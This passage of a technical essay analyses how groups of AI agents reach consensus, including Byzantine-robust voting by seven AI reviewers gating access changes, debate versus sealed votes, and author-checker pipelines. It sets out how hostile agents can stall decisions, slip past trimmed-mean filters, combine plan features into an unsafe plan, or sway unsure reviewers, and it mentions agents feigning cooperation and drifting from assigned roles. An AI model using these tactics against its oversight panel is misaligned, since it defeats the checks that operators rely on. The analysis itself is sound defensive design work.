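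This rule handles false confidence better than CP-WBFT does. Software calculates each score from the reviewer's past reliability and the consistency of the evidence, so a reviewer can't raise its score just by claiming to be certain. Because the rule adds scores and caps each at 1, even a falsified score contributes no more than that reviewer's weight. A hostile reviewer with a veto is more dangerous, since it may be able to block any change within its field.

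He and Yu tested the prototype on invented infrastructure changes. On the changes kept for the final test, it approved 0.3% of unsafe ones and blocked 3.1% of safe ones. A single agent that checked its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and blocked 8.7% of the safe ones. They also removed parts of the design one at a time:

| Configuration | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes blocked |
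|---|---:|---:|
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| No diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| No veto | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No confidence weights | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| One model family only | 21.0% | 6.8% |

In this test, the veto prevented many wrong approvals and blocked few additional safe changes. This is a much better trade-off than unanimity, probably because only some reviewers had a veto and only a confident rejection triggered it.

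The last row overstates the benefit of diversity because the two panels also differed in strength. The panel from one family used only a small, fast model, while the full design also had access to two leading general-purpose models. The changes came from templates, and the researchers wrote the rules for deciding which were safe. When they simulated reviewers with perfectly correlated errors, the full design approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

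Limits on pairs can miss larger joint failures, as He and Yu acknowledge. In the two-reviewer panels for low-risk changes, a single hostile reviewer can pass anything if one approval is enough, or block everything if both are required. An attacker therefore has reason to make a dangerous change look harmless to the scoring software, because a low score sends the change to the smallest panel.

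## Running rounds of messages until the group settles

A threshold works well when members only approve or refuse. If they have to choose one number or plan out of many, their first proposals may all differ, so they exchange messages over several rounds until they agree on one. The operator can leave the models to reach agreement themselves, or use ordinary software to control how proposals are combined and when the exchange ends.

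### Leaving convergence to the models

Berdoz and colleagues left convergence to the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in their number game, which ended in valid consensus in 41.6% of runs without hostile members. In each round, every agent read a summary of the previous round, sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop.

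Software could solve this version of the game in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the smallest starting number. The models had no such rule. They were told to look at what most agents were proposing, which doesn't help when all the proposals differ. Two agents that hold 20 and 30 can keep swapping numbers until time runs out.

Larger groups reached valid consensus less often, in 33.3% of runs with sixteen agents compared with 46.6% with four. Groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that Byzantine agents might be present and in 75.4% when it didn't, although every agent was honest in both cases. They also took about twice as long with the warning. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning possible traitors makes agreement harder. But in their published prompts, the version without the warning also told agents that everyone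 was honest and that they should trust each other. Part of the difference may therefore come from this reassurance, which an operator who expects hostile members can't truthfully give.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced success. The groups that failed mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

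The rules of the game explain part of this result. The Byzantine agents' instructions counted a missed deadline as a win and recommended voting to continue. With three or four of them in the group, stopping took eight votes, so a single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going. The experiment shows that stalling is easy, but it provides much less evidence about whether a hostile agent could steer the group to a particular number, because none of the Byzantine agents had a number to promote.

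The threat model was also restricted, and real attackers may have more options. A Byzantine agent could propose anything and lie about its reasons, but it had to send the same message to everyone, so it couldn't issue conflicting orders as the treacherous commander does. It also couldn't impersonate another agent or suppress a message.

### Dropping the extreme proposals

Anand and Pappas ran their fifteen honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and the agents often failed to agree on their own. The filter that helped them comes from classical consensus research. Before an honest agent chooses its next number, software sorts the proposals and removes the f lowest and the f highest.

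Suppose seven members propose 0, 20, 22, 23, 24, 25 and 50, and f = 2. The filter removes 0 and 20 from the bottom and 25 and 50 from the top, leaving 22, 23 and 24. If the hostile members proposed 0 and 50, it has also discarded two honest proposals, 20 and 25, but similar ones remain. If both hostile members had proposed 50, the average of all seven would have been 30.6, higher than any honest proposal, but the filter would have left 23, 24 and 25.

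The software doesn't need to identify the hostile members. Every surviving proposal has two removed proposals below it and two above it. If a survivor came from a hostile member, only one other member is hostile, so at least one removed proposal on each side is honest. Every surviving proposal therefore lies within the range of the honest proposals.

With the filter, nearly all runs ended in agreement. It still worked when Anand and Pappas set f to six but included only four, two or no Byzantine agents. With no Byzantine agents, all ten runs succeeded with the filter, compared with six of ten without it. The filter must therefore help in some way besides removing Byzantine agents' numbers, probably because agents agree more easily when they see a narrow cluster of proposals.

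The filter worked even in groups with more Byzantine agents than the classical limit allows, because those agents, which had not been told about the filter, kept to the ends of the range.

A hostile member can get past the filter by proposing an unremarkable number. Suppose the seven proposals are the same, but the hostile members sent 23 and 50, and 0 came from an honest member with an unusual view. The filter again leaves 22, 23 and 24. If the honest members move to the middle, they settle on 23, which none of them proposed. Anand and Pappas would count this as a success because they require only that the honest members end with the same number, but Berdoz and colleagues would count it as invalid.

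How much this matters depends on what the numbers mean. If honest reviewers want to limit the deployment account's access to between 20 and 25 minutes, any figure in that range is probably acceptable. But if the numbers identify accounts, account 23 may be unrelated to accounts 22 and 24.

### Plans and text

Plans have no highest or lowest value, and Anand and Pappas leave them to future work. An operator could describe each plan by several features and filter each feature separately, but the result may combine parts of different plans that are safe only in their original plans.

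Suppose three of the seven reviewers propose write access with a person approving every change, and three propose read-only access with no approval step. The seventh, which is hostile, proposes write access with no approval step. Four of the seven therefore favour write access, and four favour no approval step. If software drops the two highest and two lowest values for each feature and takes the middle of the rest, the group adopts the hostile reviewer's plan, although all six honest reviewers proposed something safer. That plan would get only one vote if the reviewers voted on whole plans.

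With free text, software also has trouble telling whether two members have proposed the same thing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives this job to another model, which is instructed to treat abbreviations and equivalent phrasing as agreement but to reject answers that overlap only partly. This suits short factual answers better than permission plans, where one overlooked exception can change what an account may do. The judging model could also be wrong or hostile, and its verdict would then override everyone else's. It is safer to have every member sign exactly the same text, or to offer structured options that software can compare.

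### Protocols with and without a leader

The easiest way to give the group one exact text to vote on is to have one member, the leader, propose it. The others then accept or reject it. If the proposal fails, another member becomes leader. A hostile leader can waste time but can't pass a proposal without a quorum.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, object to such protocols on two grounds. Several hostile leaders in a row can each waste a round, which causes long delays when every round requires slow calls to a model. The group may also accept a mediocre proposal when another member has a better one.

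Jo and Park's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. A set of worker agents answers the question in parallel, and a separate set of evaluator agents gives every answer between 0 and 20 points on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency. Software then combines the evaluators' scores for each answer by finding their geometric median, the point z that minimises

‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖

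where Aₖ is evaluator k's list of five scores. As long as most evaluators are honest, the others can't drag this point arbitrarily far from the honest scores, whereas a single wild value can do that to an average. The answer with the highest combined score wins. DecentLLMs needs only an honest majority in each set of agents, because it assumes signed messages and a known maximum delay.

On 100 multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo and Park calculated scores of 64 for a leader protocol with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for one with a simple majority, assuming that the leader always has the worst answer that could still win enough votes. DecentLLMs also took about 221 seconds to reach consensus however many Byzantine agents were present, while the time for the leader protocols rose steadily. For the timing comparison, Jo and Park assumed that the hostile members all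 lead one after another. If the order of leaders were random in a group of seven with two hostile members, the average number of hostile leaders before the first honest one would be only one-third, and most decisions would lose no time.

DecentLLMs also depends heavily on its evaluators. In one example, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0 out of 100, higher than the scores of two correct answers, even though the evaluators included strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. The geometric median limits the influence of a hostile minority, but it can't correct a mistake that most evaluators share. In another test, with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer until there were seven hostile evaluators. But the hostile workers' answers were easy to mark down because they contained advertisements and altered numbers.

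A leader protocol suits the seven reviewers when a request has a fixed text, since they have only one thing to accept or reject. A leaderless protocol is more useful when they have to find the best of several safe replacements.

### Agents that prefer different outcomes

The models in the two number games were small, and no agent had a preference about which number won. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested a much stronger model and gave the agents conflicting preferences. Thirty-six agents had up to fifty rounds to agree unanimously on red or blue. Half would earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half would earn the reverse. None would earn anything without agreement. Each agent could see only the colours of its neighbours in a network.

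In the six conditions that all the models played, groups running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 games, while groups running on six older open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080. The open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games overall, but that total includes easier conditions that Sol didn't play. The low success rates of small models are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest 2026 models can do.

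Even Sol often failed in one type of network, which had nine clusters of four agents with few links between them. It never reached agreement there without messages, and reached it in 18 of 30 games when agents could write to their neighbours. Once a cluster has settled on blue, its members see mostly blue neighbours and have little reason to switch, even if most of the network is red. The clustered groups that did agree took more rounds than groups in other networks, so a later deadline might have helped some of those that failed. In most other conditions, successful games ended within thirty rounds, and games that lasted longer tended not to reach agreement.

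Some of the open models did better when every message went to the whole network. Qwen 2.5 3B's agents then agreed in all 30 games and Mistral Large's in 28, but the agents of three models larger than Qwen 2.5 3B never agreed. Mistral Large's agents agreed in only 13 games when Jones and colleagues also let them write privately to individual neighbours. An operator who wants a group to agree should probably have its members send every message to the whole group.

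Software with access to all the preferences could settle this game immediately by counting them, breaking the eighteen-to-eighteen tie with a coin toss and announcing the colour. Every agent would then earn at least £0.15. No agent could gain by misreporting its preference, because with only two options, voting for the one it likes less never helps the one it prefers.

Sol succeeded largely because its agents readily switched colours when most of their neighbours chose the other one. This is useful when either colour is acceptable, but a security reviewer should keep its position when the majority has overlooked a breach.

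In Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, the agents had conflicting priorities in a more realistic task. Five agents, including a security reviewer and a cost optimiser, planned the launch of an emergency medical app. Each described its preferred design by six numbers between 0 and 1, and software measured their disagreement as

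D = √((‖x₁ − x̄‖² + … + ‖x₅ − x̄‖²) / 5)

where xᵢ is agent i's list of six numbers and x̄ is the group's average. The software stopped the exchange when D fell to 0.05 or the budget ran out.

Groups running on GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried three patterns of communication. Eight of the nine reported runs reached agreement within the budget. The exception, a Claude group in which every agent read all the others' proposals in each round, used up the budget just before D reached 0.05. These runs depended on instructing the agents in every round to compromise, and disagreement often grew without that instruction.

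The theory behind the experiment assumes that agents average each other's numbers with fixed weights. But the software only gave the agents these weights and left the arithmetic to them, so the theory's guarantee doesn't cover the live runs. When every agent hears from every other, exact averaging would cut D to a quarter of its value each round. From the same starting points, D would have fallen to 0.05 in two or three rounds, whereas the live groups using that pattern took nine to twelve.

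Averaging is faster than discussion, but it may give the security reviewer only part of a protection that works only when complete. In a discussion, the reviewer can at least explain why partial protection won't work. However, agents in a discussion may reach agreement by abandoning the priorities their operator gave them. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites simulated political debates in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards their model's default opinions. It therefore measures separately whether agents agree and whether they keep their priorities, and compares discussion with a mechanical averaging rule.

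Some groups can never agree. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) uses such a group to waste the resources of scammers' AI systems. One agent accepts only a formal derivation, another demands working code and a third rejects every early agreement. No answer satisfies all three, so the discussion continues until an outside limit ends it.

Operators can also create such a conflict by accident. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test inspired by behaviour in real deployments. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents can't satisfy all three instructions however well they discuss them, so the operator has to decide which one takes priority.

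### What to leave to ordinary software

Models are useful for proposing and judging values, but software should handle the steps that have an exact right answer. For the seven reviewers, those steps are checking who sent each message, keeping messages in order, counting votes, enforcing time limits and deciding when to stop. If one machine does all this, an attacker who controls it can still falsify the result, so each reviewer's machine should run the protocol and check the signatures itself.

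**Identity.** Software should check each signature and accept one vote per reviewer in each round. The models don't need to know which developer made each of the others. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families played cooperative games, such as electing a leader with at least 75% of the votes. When agents could see each other's model family, average success fell from 96% to 81%, and the groups used 55% more tokens. Agents tended to side with others that had the same label, even when the researchers had shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. An operator who mixes models to reduce shared errors should therefore keep the record of which model each reviewer uses in the software and out of the messages.

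Each message should carry a round number that its signature covers, so that a late vote from round two can't count in round three. Honest reviewers should all work from the same set of proposals. If a hostile member sends 22 to some of them and 24 to others, even a correct filter can give them different results. They then need a broadcast protocol or further rounds to remove the difference.

**Counting.** In Berdoz and colleagues' game, the models had to judge for themselves whether everyone held the same number. A program can check this without error. It should count only binding votes, because statements of intent can be false. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), for example, includes hostile agents that always announce a cooperative move and then make the selfish one.

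Waiting for every member can be slow. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, ran three models on competition mathematics problems and found that the slowest took 371 seconds per round and the fastest about 6. On easier problems, different models were slowest in different rounds, so removing one member wouldn't have eliminated the delays. With a threshold of five, the software can act on five valid endorsements without waiting for the last two reviewers.

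An early majority may not last if agents can still change their minds. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then exchange their reasoning and answer 13, 17 and 13. Stopping after the first round would have meant accepting 17, the wrong answer. In their protocol, Aegean, a leader runs the rounds, and software accepts an answer only when enough agents support it and that support has proved stable. The software then cancels any work still in progress. Aegean cut the average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with existing methods and kept accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

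Aegean assumes that a faulty member simply stops responding. A member that lies could support an answer until the group is about to accept it and then switch, which restarts the wait. To prevent this, the software can treat early proposals as provisional and then call for final votes, which members can't withdraw. It also needs a fixed limit on the number of rounds and a default for when they run out. For the access request, the default is to leave the account unchanged, so a hostile reviewer that stalls the group can block a safe change but can't get write access.

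## Deciding whether members should see each other's answers

The software that counts the votes can also control what each reviewer sees before voting. In a sealed vote, every reviewer commits to an answer before seeing anyone else's. In a discussion, the reviewers read each other's answers and reasons and may then change their own.

Discussion is useful when one reviewer notices something the others can check. If only one of the seven notices that the diagram leaves out a connection, the other six can look for it in the system's records. In a sealed vote, the six might not know about it and could still approve the request.

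Members who see each other's answers lose their independence. If seven reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote cast in secret is wrong only 3.3% of the time. If they instead talk until all seven agree, and each is still right 80% of the time on average, the group is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Copies of one model are less independent to begin with, so they lose less independence by seeing each other's answers. But those answers also give them less new information, which is probably why reading each other's estimates barely helped the copies in Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi study.

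### Debate against a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared a plain vote with debate, using groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine. The plain vote counted the answers the agents gave alone. In the debates, every agent read the others' responses and answered again, and the agents voted after the last round. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

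| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Arithmetic problems account for much of voting's lead over debate. On those problems, the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds of debate the group was right only 67% of the time. Voting on separate answers works unusually well for arithmetic because the wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Without the arithmetic problems, voting and two rounds of debate are equally accurate for Qwen, at about 73%, and voting still leads by 2.5 points for Llama.

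Debate sometimes beat voting. Agents with different professional roles answered 84.2% of medical questions correctly after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote. With a larger Qwen model, the two methods scored almost the same on school mathematics. Overall, debate seldom beat voting by much and occasionally lost by a lot, and it needs several times as many model calls. All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards.

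Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of how an agent changes its mind. The agent keeps a count for each possible answer and adds one whenever it sees that answer. Suppose its counts are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents like itself. On average three are right, and its counts become 6 and 4, which is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, its belief rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. With counts a and b, n answers read, and p = a/(a + b), the expected new belief is

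(a + np) / (a + b + n) = p

Debate moves each agent's belief up or down by chance but doesn't improve it on average. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The measured accuracy of individual agents was indeed roughly flat from round to round.

The agent in this model counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. If correct arguments persuaded agents more often than wrong ones did, beliefs would drift towards the truth. The case for discussion therefore rests on two rates. Let p be the share of members that are right at the start, c the chance that the discussion corrects a wrong member, and s the chance that it misleads a right one. Average accuracy rises only if

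(1 − p)c > ps

When 80% of the members start out right, c must be more than four times s for discussion to help. An accurate group needs a much better discussion than an inaccurate one because it has more right answers to lose.

Choi and colleagues tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the remaining rounds, and average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. This version requires the right answer to be known in advance. Two practical versions used the majority's answer in place of the right one. They improved on ordinary debate but reached only about 76%, no better than the plain vote.

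### How strongly agents follow a majority

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) measures how much agents follow each other when they have no other basis for choosing. Its 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, describes groups that ran on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each group started evenly divided between two meaningless labels, "k" and "z". Software repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's current label and asked which label it wanted to support, until all the labels matched or time ran out. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

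Let m be the share of agents that support the first label minus the share that support the second. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose the first label was close to

P = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. If 30 of 50 agents support a label, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then joins them 60% of the time, which only reproduces their share. With β = 3 it joins them 77% of the time, so a small accidental lead grows.

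Complete agreement needs a stronger force β, because an agent still picks the other label with probability about e^(−2β) when all the others agree. A group of N agents will usually contain at least one dissenter unless Ne^(−2β) is below one, so β must exceed ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

In most models β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, and all ten models are at least two years old. An operator should therefore expect seven current agents that see each other's votes to converge, even without a good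 reason.

The task had no right answer, so it measured how readily agents follow others but could not show whether following was wise. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results do not show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

In a side test in the preprint, the labels were "yes" and "no", and the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the pattern no longer held. This matters for reviewers who approve or refuse requests. An operator could ask some reviewers whether the request is safe and others whether it breaks the rule, so that "yes" doesn't always mean approval.

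These groups agreed far more readily than those of Berdoz and colleagues, whose agents also had no reason to prefer one outcome. With two labels there is nearly always a majority to follow, but sixteen agents that start with different numbers have no majority. De Marzo's agents changed their labels one at a time, while Berdoz's all moved at once and could keep swapping numbers. Software ended De Marzo's runs as soon as the labels matched, whereas Berdoz's agents had to notice that they agreed and vote to stop.

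Model strength probably also contributed, as it did within Berdoz's experiment. In De Marzo's groups of 50, the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached full agreement. The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

Seeing individual choices may also help. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that groups of 2 to 17 agents kept switching choices when they received feedback only on the group as a whole. Human players improved over repeated games, but the agents hardly did.

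### Groups that settle where their members would not

A majority can also hold agents to a position that they would not choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and a hundred pairs of real opinions, mostly on social and political questions. They added a term h for the model's own leaning:

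P = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

In an invented case with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time. If 95% of the group holds the opposite opinion, the agent chooses the one it leans towards only 6% of the time, so the majority opinion persists. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can remain stuck on the opinion its members lean against.

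The researchers also placed 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their answer, beside 50 ordinary Gemma agents. On one question, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On another, where the model's own leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. An operator who finds hostile members after a discussion therefore can't assume that removing them repairs the result. The group has to return to its sealed first answers or start again with fresh copies of the agents.

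Groups can even develop preferences that their members lack. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play a naming game. Randomly paired agents each chose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Matching raised both agents' scores and a mismatch lowered them. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and all agents in a group ran on the same model. To study large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents.

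GPT-4o agents were initially neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of a hundred in 98% and groups of a thousand in nearly all. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. The four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups running on two of them settled on "her" and groups running on the other two settled on "his".

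The cause is the agents' memory. An agent that is neutral with no history may still lean towards one word after a few mixed encounters, and each choice it then makes enters another agent's memory. Early luck can outweigh this leaning in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, so the leaning determines which word the group settles on. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" only for a gap between the group's outcome and its members' initial preferences, and neither word in a pair was correct. Still, the result means that testing one reviewer alone, or three together, may not show what seven will do.

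In Flint and colleagues' study, larger groups were more predictable, whereas De Marzo's groups could no longer agree once they grew large enough. Flint and colleagues point out that De Marzo's agents saw the whole group's choices, while their own saw only those of recent partners.

### When members hold different evidence

No agent in these experiments had evidence that the others lacked. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from Harvard and NTT Research, gave each agent its own evidence. Software hides one of 28 national flags and shows each agent a small fragment of it, which may fit one country or several. The agents then exchange guesses in pairs, each with a one-sentence reason.

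The average share of GPT-4o agents that ended with the right country was highest in groups of 16. The table shows how the runs ended, using ranges because the results depend on how strictly one defines a consensus and a split. In the remaining runs, the agents' answers were spread over several countries.

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split into camps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
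| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

A group size of sixteen is a poor rule of thumb for other tasks. It comes from about forty runs per group size with one old model, and groups of four reached a correct consensus just as often. The larger groups did better because fewer of them agreed on a wrong country. NTT Research's announcement, *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many* (2026), applies the study to businesses, but Pavlova and Tanaka themselves warn against using it to draw conclusions about deployed systems.

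They attribute the camps to which fragments a group happens to receive. If a fragment points clearly to a given country with probability a, the probability that nobody in a group of N has such a fragment is (1 − a)^N. In one setting of their model, about 29% of fragments point clearly to the right country and 16% to one particular wrong country. A quarter of groups of four then have no clear evidence for the right country, so they agree by chance or on the wrong one. Nearly every group of 16 has such evidence, but 94% of them also include at least one agent with clear evidence for that wrong country. Agents with clear evidence don't give way, and the uncertain ones keep hearing both sides.

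A split among the seven reviewers is a safer failure than a wrong consensus, which would grant write access. Approval takes five votes, so a four-to-three split leaves the account unchanged.

Models differ in how easily they abandon an answer that the evidence supports. Pavlova and Tanaka gave single agents a fragment that fitted only one country and eight earlier messages, some of which named a wrong country. As the number of wrong messages grew, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to abandon the right answer, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept it. An operator can test candidate reviewers the same way, with a request that the evidence clearly shows is flawed and a growing number of false approvals.

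But agents sometimes do better when they rely on each other. When eight agents could all see each other's reports, stronger instructions to rely on those reports raised the average share of right answers from 54% to 81%. Most agents had ambiguous fragments, so they benefited from listening to agents with clearer ones.

### What one member can do

A single member with good evidence can change a whole group. In one Flag Game run with eight agents, only 25% ended with the right country. When Pavlova and Tanaka replaced one agent's fragment with a clear one, the share rose to 100% if that agent's message could reach the others early, but only to 38% if it travelled more slowly. Each figure comes from one game, but over ten runs, giving the early agent the clear fragment raised accuracy by about 40 points on average.

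Pavlova and Tanaka planted only true evidence, but a convincing false claim might spread in the same way, as one did among the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pavlova and Tanaka's model gives a rough idea of how much influence a hostile reviewer could gain. Suppose one of the seven reviewers always argues for approving a request, two have decisive evidence against it, and the other four are unsure and repeatedly copy randomly chosen reviewers. One of the three reviewers that never change their answers is hostile, so each unsure reviewer sides with it a third of the time in the long run. The hostile reviewer then controls 2.3 votes on average, counting its own, compared with one in a sealed vote. If nobody has decisive evidence against the request, all six other reviewers eventually follow the hostile one.

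The rule for ending the discussion also matters. In the same example, all four unsure reviewers side with the hostile one about one-fifteenth of the time, which gives it the five votes it needs. If the software ends the discussion as soon as five reviewers approve, the hostile reviewer only has to keep talking until that happens. The fixed number of rounds and binding final vote that guard against stalling also remove this advantage. Real reviewers weigh arguments instead of copying at random, so a member could do better or worse than these figures depending on how persuasive it is.

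### A procedure for the seven reviewers

An operator can keep most of the benefit of both methods by holding the discussion between two sealed votes.

1. Collect sealed first answers. Each reviewer signs a verdict, its reasons and the evidence it used, and the software reveals nothing until all have answered or the deadline has passed. Choi and colleagues tested voting on separate first answers, though without hostile members.

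2. Decide whether the request justifies a discussion. It does if the reviewers hold different evidence, or if a program or a reliable record can check their arguments, as with a missing connection, a mathematical proof or a software bug. If all seven have read the same documents and can only offer their judgement, the sealed vote should stand. The Flag Game supports discussion when evidence is divided. The support for checkable arguments is indirect and comes from the debates in which software protected right answers.

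3. Reveal reasons before tallies. The software gives every reviewer the same list of factual claims at the same time, without names or vote counts. It lists each claim once, so that a claim repeated by five copies doesn't look like five confirmations. Pavlova and Tanaka found that when messages included reasons, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to consider other answers that fitted their own evidence. None of these experiments gave a whole group the reasons while hiding the answers, so this step is largely untested.

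4. Take a second sealed vote after a fixed number of rounds, and record changes of mind separately. A reviewer that switches to approval must name the claim that persuaded it, and the switch counts only if a check confirms that claim. A switch to refusal always counts, because refusal leaves the account unchanged. A hostile reviewer can then talk others into blocking a safe request, but to win approvals it needs a claim that is true and still misleading. This rule is also untested.

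5. Compare the two votes on requests whose correct answers are known. The operator counts how many wrong reviewers the discussion corrected and how many right ones it misled, and keeps the discussion only if the second vote is more accurate than the first. Choi and colleagues made the comparison between votes on public benchmarks. The operator has to repeat it with its own kind of request and the full group of seven, since both the models and the size of the group can change the result.

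## Arranging agents in a sequence of authors and checkers

All seven reviewers in a committee read the same request and cast one vote each, but agents in a pipeline work mainly from what the previous agent passed on and may not vote at all. For example, one agent might describe how the production system is connected, another draft the permission change, another check the draft against the isolation rule, and a last one apply it.

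A sequence gives some agents far more influence than a single vote would. If the description leaves out a connection, the draft looks safe to every later agent, and the checker can approve it without making a mistake. The agent that applies the change can also do damage, because it acts after the last check. In Sumner's trial run, for example, one agent applied the corrections that two reviewers had requested. Such an agent could introduce faults that the reviewers never saw. An operator can remove this risk by having ordinary software apply exactly the text that the checkers approved.

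Whether a pipeline of seven agents can tolerate one hostile member depends on that member's position. The rule N ≥ 3f + 1 doesn't help here because it treats members as interchangeable.

### Errors that get past two checkers

Suppose an author makes an error in 10% of its outputs, and two checkers each catch 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is

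0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.004

or 0.4%. Now suppose 15% of the author's errors are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because all three agents run on the same model. Each checker still catches 80% of errors overall, so it must catch 0.80/0.85, or 94.1%, of the visible ones and miss 5.9% of them. The share of outputs with an uncaught error is then

0.10 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059²) = 0.0153

or about 1.5%, nearly four times as high. A third checker of the same kind would reduce the first figure to 0.08% but leave the second at 1.5%, because no number of such checkers can catch the invisible errors.

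Each checker alone catches 80% of errors whether or not the two share a blind spot, so the operator has to count the errors that both miss, as when choosing committee members. Out of 1,000 errors, both checkers would miss about 40 if they err independently and about 153 if they share the blind spot.

Checkers should be tested on errors made by the author whose work they will check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on chains of checkers that must all accept, points out that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that the author it checks tends to make. It also cites evidence that stronger authors make errors that are harder to detect. An operator who upgrades the author therefore has to test the checkers again.

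The same problem arises when a model writes both a program and its tests. *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains that a model can overlook a case when writing the program and overlook it again when writing the tests, so the program passes. The paper suggests recording which model wrote each test and flagging any written by the program's author, as an organisation would flag a conflict of interest.

### Repairing what a checker finds

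Agents often fail to repair an error even after a check has caught it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that checked their own work on computer tasks. They started a check in 99.5% of cases, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 24% to 76%, and agents that repaired more of their errors also completed more tasks.

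A separate reviewer helps only if it is strong enough. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested different reviewers with the same capable author on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A mid-strength reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without making any correct answers wrong. The weakest reviewer changed no final answers but doubled the cost. An operator who checked only that a review had taken place would have seen no difference between the two reviewers.

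In an experiment cited by the same paper, a pipeline's reviewer criticised more accurately than agents in an open discussion did (precision of 0.861 against 0.644). The pipeline still did worse, because its reviewer's criticisms were less likely to affect the final answer.

Failed repairs matter more in longer pipelines. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, work through an example with five stages, in each of which an author errs 10% of the time. Without reliable checks, at least one error gets through in 41% of runs, or 45% if an error at one stage makes errors at the next more likely. They then add three checkers to each stage. If each checker misses a share p of errors, and ρ is the probability that they all succeed or fail together, the share that all three miss is

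ρp + (1 − ρ)p³

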